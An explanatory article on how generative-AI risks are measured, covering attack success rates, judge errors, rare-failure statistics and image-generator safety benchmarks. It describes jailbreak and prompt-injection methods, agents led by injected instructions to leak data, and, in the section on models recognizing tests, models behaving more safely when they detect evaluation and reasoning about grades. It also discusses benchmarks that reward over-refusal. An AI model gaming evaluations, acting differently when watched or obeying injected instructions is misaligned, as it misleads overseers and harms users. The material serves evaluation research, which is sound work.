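# How the risks of generative AI are measured in models, applications and use, for images, code and multimodal systems

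## What is measured, and at which layer

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing data and uses them to produce new text, pictures, sound, video or computer code. Every generative AI product is built around a model, the trained program that turns an input (the prompt) into an output. People sometimes use these products to cause harm deliberately, as when someone makes a fake nude picture of a real person, but harm can also be unintended, as when a doctor relies on a machine-written summary of a patient's notes that contains an invented detail. Measuring either kind of harm first requires deciding what to count and whether to look for it in the model, in the product built around the model, or among the people who use the product.

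### Risk, hazard and harm

The generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences. A frequent, trivial event may therefore carry the same risk as a rare, grave one, and a test that reports only how often something happens measures only one of the two components of risk. The definition comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency is now revising. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This instruction affects which consequences are considered worth counting but does not change the definition of risk.

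A hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes from safety engineering. It gets a number only when someone rates how likely and how severe the harm is. In an example from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the hazard is a language model whose biased text disproportionately harms or benefits certain groups. The risk follows from ratings of likelihood and severity, which is "critical" in this case because several people may suffer injury. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry and university consortium, uses "hazard" for whole categories such as violent crime or self-harm. It separates hazards from attacks, the techniques people use to draw hazardous output from a system, because one technique can serve many hazards.

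Harm is the damage itself, and it is the hardest of the three terms to define. NIST notes that it presumes a baseline, a situation that the AI makes worse. For a stolen password, the baseline is obvious. But if an image generator draws nine men whenever someone asks for ten doctors, people will disagree about whether to compare that with the actual share of men in the profession, an even split, or the results of a picture search. Choosing a baseline is also difficult for dangerous information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term marginal risk for what a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. An answer that repeats the first page of search results may fail a safety test but add almost no marginal risk.

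### Three layers

The model layer is the trained model on its own. A tester gives it prompts and judges the outputs. The application layer is the product around the model: the developer's standing instructions, filters, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can operate, and the interface. The user layer is what happens when people use the application, including what they believe, do or suffer as a result.

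The application layer needs separate treatment because the parts it adds to a model change the outcome. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework that grew out of tests on several chatbots, traces distinct safety risks to these additions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attaches risk to the combination of the model, the application and the delegated authority, meaning what the system has permission to do. The same model might look up train times in one product and send payments in another, so the same mistake could make someone miss a train or lose money. The survey therefore ranks deployments by their exposure (how many users, documents and tools can reach the system) as well as by the feasibility of an attack, its impact, the maturity of the defences and how much of the system's behaviour its operators can observe.

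Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor titled a newsletter post "AI safety is not a model property". *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts several of their important points but objects to the blanket rule, arguing that some protections make sense inside the model and others in the system or its setting. The reply seems right at least for open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. People who run such a model themselves can leave out the product's filters, so the only protections left are those in the model. Even these may not last long. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that powerful open-weight models figure in many misuse incidents and that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

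An older division, from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), sorts tests into capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In the paper's example, misinformation, a capability test measures how often a system produces false statements. Finding out whether anyone believes them takes a study of people, because belief depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the product labels its output. Finding out whether false statements wear down trust in shared media means looking at institutions, including whether fact-checkers are present.

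The two schemes overlap only partly. The 2023 scheme by Weidinger and colleagues counts filters as part of the system whose capability is tested, and places concrete applications, such as use in a hospital, under human interaction. The division into model, application and user puts filters and the product in a separate layer. This is useful because a developer can change a filter overnight without retraining the model, and a test of the model alone will not detect the change. Weidinger and colleagues' scheme extends further, to effects on labour markets or the natural environment that become visible only with wide adoption.

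In 2023, most testing was at the innermost layer, capability. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of the evaluations it reviewed measured capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three quarters covered text output, while only four covered audio and none covered video. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites another count, up to December 2023, in which fewer than 6% of evaluations considered interaction between people and AI. Both counts are three years old and cover published tests, so they show where researchers had looked, which may have little to do with where the harm was.

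### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models because each model faces the same questions. The judge, which applies the rule, can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) or another language model. Judges make mistakes. For example, Maple and colleagues checked their automated judges against human labels and found that the judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Using human judges does not make a test a study of users. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) likens human judges to measuring instruments, since they grade an output and nobody observes what they would have done with it.

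A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the model that blocks unsafe inputs or outputs. It works separately from the model's own refusals, which come from training. NIST (2025) uses the word differently in its ARIA pilot, where a guardrail is a requirement about which information an application may share and which it must withhold.

A jailbreak is an input that a user designs to make a system produce what its rules forbid, for example by framing the request as a scene in a play. In prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, an email or an image, and the system takes them in while working for an unsuspecting user. NIST uses the term more broadly to include direct prompt injection, in which an attacker types malicious prompts straight into a system. This overlaps with jailbreaking. The narrower sense is useful because it separates attacks by the user from attacks in which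 the user is usually the victim.

### Three kinds of system

An image generator turns a written description, sometimes together with a picture to alter, into a new picture. Its gravest misuse is making sexual images of children, and of real adults without their consent. According to NIST, the production of non-consensual images had moved from niche forums to automated online businesses by 2024. Casper and Mindermann list "nudification", which makes a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, among the misuses that have grown sharply. Deepfakes, realistic depictions of things that never happened, are also used for fraud and propaganda. In 2023, a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly pushed the stock market down. Ordinary requests can go wrong too. When prompted for chief executives, doctors or judges, the generators of the time drew too few women, members of racial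 minorities and people with disabilities. A written answer can say that weddings vary, but a picture has to show a particular wedding, with one culture's clothes and objects. Much of what makes a picture harmful also depends on facts that someone who sees only the image cannot know, such as whether the person in it exists or agreed to it.

A code generator writes program text for a person to inspect and run. A coding agent also runs the code itself, reads the error messages and revises, over many steps. An innocent request may produce code that works but leaves an opening for an intruder. A criminal may ask for malware, or for help finding weaknesses in other people's software. Models have become much better at finding such weaknesses. Casper and Mindermann report that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%, which helps whoever finds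 them first, whether defender or attacker. They also stress that agents act directly on their surroundings. An agent can delete the wrong files, or follow an injected instruction and send private data to a stranger. The tester therefore has to judge the whole sequence of actions, because the final message may look fine even when an earlier action did harm.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. People use such models to read documents, describe photographs and navigate screens. The model may describe something that is not in the picture or reveal personal details about a stranger in it. It may also treat words in the image as a command, so any picture could carry a prompt injection. Other harms come from combining words and picture. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a skunk but may be harassment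 beside a group of people. A filter that checks the caption and the picture separately will pass both.

### From requests to harms

For one kind of harm, over one period, the pieces fit together as a multiplication:

harms = requests × share that are risky × share of those the model answers unsafely × share of unsafe answers that pass the guardrails × share of those that lead to harm

The table works this through for an imaginary product. All the values in it are invented.

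| Factor | Invented value | Left after this step | Evidence that can estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 million | 10,000,000 | The provider's usage records |
| Risky requests | 0.5% | 50,000 | Samples of real use |
| Answered unsafely by the model | 20% | 10,000 | Benchmarks and attacks on the model alone |
| Past the guardrails | 10% | 1,000 | Tests of the whole application |
| Leading to harm | 5% | 50 | Studies with people, follow-up of incidents |

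The result is 50 harms, or one for every 200,000 requests. The multiplication is valid only because each share applies just to what the previous step let through. The 10%, for example, is the filter's failure rate on answers the model has already got wrong. Its failure rate on other unsafe text may be lower, because a request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

"Risky" should also be read broadly, to include both malicious requests and innocent ones that might get a dangerous answer, such as a request for the code of a login page. For code generators, the second factor could therefore be far above 0.5%. For images, the last factor can exceed one: if strangers repost a fake image and it harms its subject repeatedly, the "share" becomes an average number of harms per image.

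Most published testing concerns the third factor. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on 264 hazardous text prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and then on versions of those prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers was 11.08% for the plain prompts and 18.65% under attack. Replacing the 20% in the invented chain with these figures would give about 28 and 47 harms. Neither number is a forecast, because the researchers chose prompts that were hazardous and suited to rewriting, and real users bring a different mix. Results also varied widely between systems. The share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points in the three smaller systems, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

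A tester who can reach a product only through its interface can measure the third and fourth factors multiplied together, but not separately. In the example, 2% of risky requests end with an unsafe answer on the screen, and the test cannot show whether the rate is low because the model rarely produces unsafe answers or because a filter blocks them. The benchmark of Maple and colleagues accepts both bare models and systems with guardrails, and they expect the systems with guardrails to do better.

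This testing cannot measure the second factor, the share of requests that are risky. If that share were 1% instead of 0.5%, the 50 harms would become 100, even if the other factors were known exactly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions against using results from controlled tests or red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) to estimate how often a failure occurs in deployment. For scams, blackmail and intimate images, Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases but little systematic data on prevalence or severity.

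The fifth factor is also hard to measure because it probably isn't constant. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), outcomes for people depend on the user, the context and the course of the interaction, and models with comparable capability scores can lead to different outcomes. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly criticizes tests that judge isolated prompts and answers without considering who is asking and why. We could infer little about teenagers using a companion chatbot from a 5% figure for adults using a search assistant. Incident reports cover harms that have already happened, but they miss unreported harms and rarely include the number of requests, which is needed to calculate a rate.

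Even if the figure of 50 were accurate, it would only count events, while NIST's definition of risk also includes their consequences. The formula gives the same number for fifty insulting captions and fifty emptied bank accounts, so each kind of harm needs its own chain and its own estimate of severity.

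## When a risk score means what it says

Tests of a model on its own usually produce an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a test obtained an output judged unsafe. People compare these rates like exam marks, so a new jailbreak that scores 0.65 against some model seems better than an older one that scores 0.40. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment, and 40% on the usual one, are alive after three years. Even when both percentages are correct, calling the new drug superior is a claim about patients outside the trial, and it assumes that survival matters more than side effects or cost. No competent medical study would compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, but the paper found very similar comparisons in widely cited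 jailbreak studies.

### From a vague concept to a number

"Safety" is too vague to measure directly. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft borrow a procedure from the social sciences for turning such a concept into a number. The evaluator chooses one precise meaning, builds a test that applies it, and runs the test. For example, a bank worried about phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords, might call an output unsafe if a person without technical skills could use it to imitate a login page. The bank might then test a system with 100 written requests, use a language model to judge the answers, and find that 31 are unsafe.

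A faulty test and a faulty definition are separate problems. The paper gives a deliberately absurd example in which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this rule without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. Most jailbreak studies use a more plausible definition, in which refusing a harmful request is safe and complying is unsafe. That definition is also open to challenge, because a model can comply with an alarming request and produce something useless.

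The precise definition takes the form of a threat model, which has three parts. The success criterion determines which outputs count as unsafe for a given request. The distribution of goals describes which harmful requests the claim is about and how common each of them is. The conditions cover the rest, such as the developer's standing instructions, the settings of the model and what the attacker knows. Together they fix the estimand, the true quantity that a score is meant to estimate. With one try per request, it is:

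a = the probability that the answer to a request drawn from the distribution meets the success criterion

Nobody can observe a, so testers estimate it with the attack success rate, roughly as a poll estimates an election result. They use a list of prompts in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criterion.

Risk estimates can depend heavily on the choice of distribution. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) weighted the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, by how often each kind of request appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of benchmark prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity, so it answered the second group about twice as often. After weighting, the estimates were about 1 answered self-harm request and 7 answered hate requests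 per 100,000 queries. This calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, which may be wrong, but it shows that using the unweighted rates means treating every category as equally common.

Comparing categories within one benchmark has a similar problem. If a model fails more often on adult content than on crime, the prompts about crime may just be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving someone a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing categories would make sense if the prompts were drawn from actual use, because the difference in failure rates would then reflect what users encounter.

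Test conditions matter most when an attacker tunes the attack. Some researchers score a jailbreak on the same prompts they used to tune it, and others score it on new prompts. They may tune it on the target model, or on a different model in the hope that it will carry over. They may report any of these results as an attack success rate.

Running an identical test on two systems does not guarantee that their scores are comparable. If a developer has trained a new version on data that includes the benchmark, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Sometimes a comparison requires different tests. To compare toxic output in English and French for a Canadian product, a tester needs one definition of toxicity and a separate set of prompts suited to each language.

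### One try or many

An attack success rate, despite its name, is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, and a tester may make many attempts at each goal. The one-shot rate is the share of prompts for which a single attempt succeeds. The any-of-k rate is the share for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose that a prompt has a probability p of producing an unsafe answer on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance of a safe answer on one try is 1 − p. The chance of k safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is therefore:

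1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per try (p) | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues critique. Huang's group compared its own jailbreak with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The established method adds a string of characters to the prompt and improves the string over 500 steps, and the group generated one answer from the final version. Its own method left the prompt alone and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It generated eight answers with each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per prompt, and a scoring program chose the most promising one to send to the judge. The reported success rates were 0.89 for the new method and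 0.31 for the old one. The new method may well be better, but we can't tell from these rates, because the first is close to the chance that at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while the second is the chance that a single answer does. A fairer comparison would also have given the established method 392 tries, using strings from its 500 steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 49 answers per prompt at each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and changed only at the most random ones, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. The any-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays flat because p differs from prompt to prompt. If a fifth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, both rates are 0.20. If every prompt fails on a fifth of its tries, the one-shot rate is still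 0.20, but the any-of-49 rate is above 0.999. More random settings moved the model towards the second pattern, giving many previously safe prompts a small chance of failure. Putting a published average into the formula as p therefore doesn't give the any-of-k rate. Calculating that rate requires the separate rate for each prompt, which few studies publish.

Another re-run shows how much repetition alone can raise a score. Junjie Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per goal but giving the plain prompts, their baseline, only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain prompts scored 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues submitted the same 160 plain prompts 50 times each, at a highly random sampling setting, the score rose to 0.83. The best jailbreak had scored 0.88 on that model, and many of the others had scored below 0.6. The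 two groups used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Llama 2 is also an old model, so its scores illustrate the effect of repetition but are no guide to current products.

The appropriate rate depends on who is using the model. In a chain from requests to harms, the share of risky requests that the model answers unsafely is a one-shot rate, because each request counts once. An any-of-k rate better describes the risk from a determined attacker who can regenerate answers many times, with k set by the attacker's patience and any limits on use. Image generators fall in between, since many return several pictures per request and so give even an innocent user several chances of an unsafe one. A published rate is hard to use without k, and labels don't reliably indicate it. One study uses "Top-1" for a rate in which any successful attempt counts, and another uses it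 for the rate of the single best jailbreak template across all prompts.

### "Harmful" prompts that break no rule

Counting attempts correctly is of little use if the prompts are not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Even without a jailbreak, the models were counted as failing on 31% to 52% of the prompts, and on 80% to 94% in certain categories, including adult content. Rates this high suggest that either the models were remarkably unsafe or the test was flawed.

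Among the prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues read, one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps and another was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. A helpful answer to either would not break any provider's rules on any reasonable reading. For the category of political activities, Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented the result as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten prompts in this category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. Complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

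Many of the borderline prompts begin with "Can you". A model may truthfully reply that it can write campaign material, but not write any, and a judge may record this reply as a violation. When Llama 3 was asked for campaign materials suited to various demographic groups, it asked for more details, apparently thinking the request was about marketing. It refused the one prompt that clearly called for a violation.

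This is a failure of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure. The political prompts mostly measure whether a model will discuss politics. They also reward over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, because a model that refuses to talk about dating apps gets a better safety score. The full audit covers only ten prompts from one benchmark, so we cannot use it to estimate how common the defect is. Choosing prompts more carefully may not fix the problem, because in the seven borderline cases the auditors could not say whether a helpful answer would break the policy, even while consulting it.

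### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it flags by mistake. If a share a of the outputs is truly unsafe, the judge correctly flags TPR × a of the total. It also wrongly flags FPR × (1 − a). On average, then, with one try per prompt:

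expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct two equally safe systems with different scores. Each gives an unsafe answer half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the expected score is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. For the first system, the expected score with a = 0.5 means that the judge's two rates add up to 0.92, and the accuracy of 0.8 means that they differ by 0.60, so they are 0.76 and 0.16. The same steps give 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

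| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe (a) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Anyone who knows the judge's rates can run the formula backwards:

a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first system this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for the second (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both come to 0.5.

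Dividing by 0.60 to correct the score enlarges its sampling error by two thirds, and if the judge's two rates are close together, the result is almost worthless. The rates have to be estimated separately for each system from outputs that people have labelled, and labelling requires a clear success criterion. The same applies to the image classifiers that judge outputs in many tests of image generators.

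False positives matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 1% of a system's answers are unsafe. The expected score is 5.85%, most of it from false alarms. If the developer eliminated every unsafe answer, the score would fall only to 5%. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to err by flagging safe answers as unsafe, so such judges are least informative about the safest systems.

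In practice, judges' error rates do differ between systems. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often labelled a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, as harmful. In another of their tests, which Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with rates of 64% and 36%. At least one judge must have been badly wrong about at least one model.

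Repeated tries make this worse because each one gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If a system never produces anything unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 1% of answers at random, the any-of-50 rate is still 39%, by the same formula as before. Very random settings can also produce garbled text, and other researchers have found that judges sometimes mistake nonsensical answers for successful attacks. Some of Llama 2's rise from 0.31 to 0.83 may therefore reflect the judge's errors, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

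### Small samples and rare failures

Even with a perfect judge and well-chosen prompts, a score from a limited sample is uncertain. If 20 out of 100 prompts fail, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%, so another system with 28 failures might be no worse. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. They recommend calling such a result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, so that readers don't apply it beyond the test.

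A result of zero failures is the easiest to misread. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 1,000 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit after n clean trials is close to 3/n. For the 50,000 risky requests in the previous section's invented chain, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 150 unsafe answers before any filtering. Maple and colleagues used 24 plain prompts for each hazard, so a system that passed all 24 could still fail on almost 12% of similar prompts. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, a tester would need about 3 million clean trials.

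The trials also have to be independent. If a thousand trials consist of ten prompts repeated a hundred times each, they provide a lot of evidence about those ten prompts but very little about any others.

Repetition can, however, help testers estimate how likely each prompt is to produce an unsafe answer. A test that submits each prompt once records only a pass or a fail, and a prompt with a one in 10,000 chance of an unsafe answer will almost certainly pass. Estimating that chance for each prompt shows which prompts are most likely to fail, even if none has failed yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such estimates to forecast how risk grows with the number of queries in deployment. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in 500 years from 50 years of river levels. It extrapolates from the riskiest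 prompts in a small test, as hydrologists do from the highest recorded floods.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) states the problem as a formula. If F is the share of queries whose risk is at or below some threshold, and users send n independent queries, then the chance that at least one query exceeds the threshold is:

1 − F^n

This is the any-of-k formula again, with queries in place of tries. If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, a test with 1,000 queries has less than a 10% chance of including one, but a product that receives 100,000 queries will almost certainly get one. F is hard to estimate when the test contains no query above the threshold. Extreme value theory addresses this by extrapolating from the shape of the upper end of the distribution.

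To test this, the researchers took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 queries. They made the forecast from a random 30% and treated the remaining 70% as deployment queries. They report that estimates from the smaller set can model the risk in the larger one. This is a mild test because the "deployment" set was little more than twice the size of the other and came from the same pool of paraphrases. A real product may receive thousands of times more queries than its developer tested, including requests that no tester thought of. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that its forecasts depend on past queries being representative of future ones. It suggests building test sets from earlier usage or small trial releases, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive.

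The alternative is to search for failures deliberately, as red-teamers do. This can turn up a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it, and can miss a common one because the testers looked in the wrong place. Finding a failure does prove that it is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism as long as nobody turns the results into a rate and compares it with other rates.

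### Models that recognize tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in use as it does in a test, which is doubtful for recent models. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that researchers were testing it. In one exchange the model wrote that it would "prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". Newer models appear to recognize tests more often. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes more signs of "evaluation awareness" in the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models had similar results, by his account, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

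A model that gets better at recognizing tests can get a better score without becoming safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognizes as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If the next version recognizes 95%, the measured rate falls by about half, to 1.45%. Users still face a rate of 10%, because the model doesn't mistake their requests for tests. Signs of awareness show that a model has noticed a test, but not how much its behaviour changed as a result. Without that figure, nobody can correct the score as they could for a judge's errors. For the same reason, similar scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are weak evidence that the two are equally safe in use. Mowshowitz goes further and takes the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, because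 he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

Signs that a model recognizes a test are also hard to count, because testers mostly find them in the model's written reasoning. A model may recognize a test without writing anything about it, as Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra already did. It can also be hard to tell whether a model believes it is in a test or in training. OpenAI found this in its research on "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how a response will be graded or rewarded. In one example, a model filling in a survey about power-seeking used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. The researchers want models to avoid harmful actions in deployment because the models are aligned. A model that avoids such actions because it expects a grade may act differently when it expects none.

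Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by using material from real use. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol partly on difficult requests from its own products, and reports that the newer model responded more safely. Requests from real users should look less artificial than prompts made up by a researcher, but a model might still detect other signs of a test, such as a simulated tool that behaves oddly.

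Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The rule for clean trials has the same limit. If a model recognizes all 1,000 trials as tests, the bound of 0.3% applies only to its behaviour in tests that it recognizes. Another 10,000 trials of the same kind would tighten that bound but provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

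## Testing image generators

Testers measure how often an image generator produces unsafe pictures much as they test a chatbot. They collect prompts, generate one or more pictures from each, have an automatic judge label every picture, and report the share labeled unsafe. The number of pictures per prompt, the prompts themselves and the judge all affect the result.

### Two rates from the same pictures

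Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, generated ten pictures from each prompt and reported two rates. For N prompts with K pictures each, these are:

per-image rate = unsafe pictures / (N × K)

per-prompt rate = prompts with at least one unsafe picture / N

The per-prompt rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the K pictures generated is unsafe, which makes it an any-of-k rate with k = K. If each picture independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the per-prompt rate for ten pictures is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which is about eight times the per-image rate.

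Unsafe pictures cluster in certain prompts. In tests of FLUX.1 Dev, an open-weight generator, 24.7% of pictures were unsafe (the per-image rate), and 54.0% of prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in ten tries (the per-prompt rate). If every picture had carried the same 24.7% chance of being unsafe, the per-prompt rate would have been about 94%. The prompts that produced any unsafe pictures produced an average of 4.6 each.

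A safety measure can lower one of the two rates and raise the other. SAeUron, a method that suppresses unwanted concepts inside the model, lowered FLUX's per-image rate to 21.0% but raised its per-prompt rate to 57.3%. FLUX produced fewer unsafe images, but they were spread over more prompts. SAeUron would therefore make FLUX slightly safer for a user who requests one image at a time, but slightly less safe for a user who requests ten.

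Rates with the same name may also count different things. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares filters with modified models by "attack success rate". For filters, this is the share of unsafe prompts they let through, but for modified models it is the share that lead to unsafe pictures. The measure is harsher on filters, because a prompt that passes a filter may still produce a harmless picture.

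### What the judges can see

Tests of image generators often use two programs, NudeNet and Q16, to judge the pictures. NudeNet checks for exposed body parts. Q16 checks for other disturbing material, such as violence. It uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, giving a picture and a matching description similar lists. Q16 then checks whether a picture's numbers are closer to those it has learned for risky pictures or for safe ones.

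Qi and colleagues use NudeNet for sexual content and Q16 for everything else. Xue and colleagues run both programs on every picture and count it as unsafe if either flags it. This catches more unsafe pictures but also adds false alarms. If each program wrongly flagged 5% of safe pictures, and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly flag nearly 10%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, measured how many risky pictures various judges catch. Besides Q16, they tested a detector of sexual images, which does a similar job to NudeNet, and several multimodal models, which can answer questions about a picture. The table shows some of the results, and its last two rows are for a small version of the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL.

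| Judge | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Illegal trade | Company logos | Average of 14 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 11% | 89% | 21% | 0.2% | 48% |
| Sexual-image detector | 98% | 2% | 23% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Qwen, given a definition of the category | 97% | 92% | 2% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen, told what to look for | 95% | 92% | 86% | 95% | 92% |

A tester who relied on Q16 alone would conclude that most generators hardly ever produce pornography. A multimodal model is more versatile, but it does badly when the definition of a risk is vague. For example, "illegal trade" might include two people exchanging a bag in an alley, but the definition doesn't specify this. For the last row, people had already looked at pictures from each prompt and written down what made them risky, so the model only had to check whether a new picture contained that element. This works well for a fixed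 set of prompts, but the model will pass a picture that is unsafe for some other reason, and someone has to write a new description for every new prompt.

All these figures are true positive rates. A judge that flagged every picture would score 100%, so the table can't show which judge is best overall.

Judges also differ in strictness. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran four of them on the same 7.94 million synthetic pictures. Three flagged between 1.2% and 2.4%, while the fourth, Llama Guard 3, flagged 12.8%. On 1.5 million real photographs, Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.4% and the others about 1%, so a judge's strictness on one kind of picture poorly predicts its strictness on another. The judges' unsafe rates for a single generator ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but the judges broadly agreed on which generators were worse. Comparing generators using the same judge is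 therefore more trustworthy than relying on any one rate.

### T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang and colleagues drew up six categories of risk from the usage policies of seven companies and image services, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Google. The categories, which they divided into 14 types, are pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity.

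They then collected 12,251 prompts. The prompts for pornography, violence and disturbing content came from older test sets. For copyright, they gave a language model pictures of 203 Disney and Pokémon characters and the logos of 200 companies, and asked it to write prompts that would reproduce them. For illegal activities, the language model listed objects and scenes associated with crime and combined them at random.

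The language model rewrote the prompts to make them clearer, but it refused to rewrite the pornographic ones, so the researchers trained another model to do that. They removed near-duplicates and used the language model to sort the remaining prompts into types, and people checked the results. They generated four pictures from each prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX, and discarded any prompt whose pictures did not show the intended risk. This left 6,432 prompts. Finally, people recorded what made the pictures risky.

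The selection of prompts makes this a demanding test. When eight generators each made one picture per prompt, the sexual-image detector and Q16 flagged a picture as risky for an average of 74% of the prompts in the shared categories. For I2P, the older prompt set that Xue and colleagues used, the average for the same generators was 32%.

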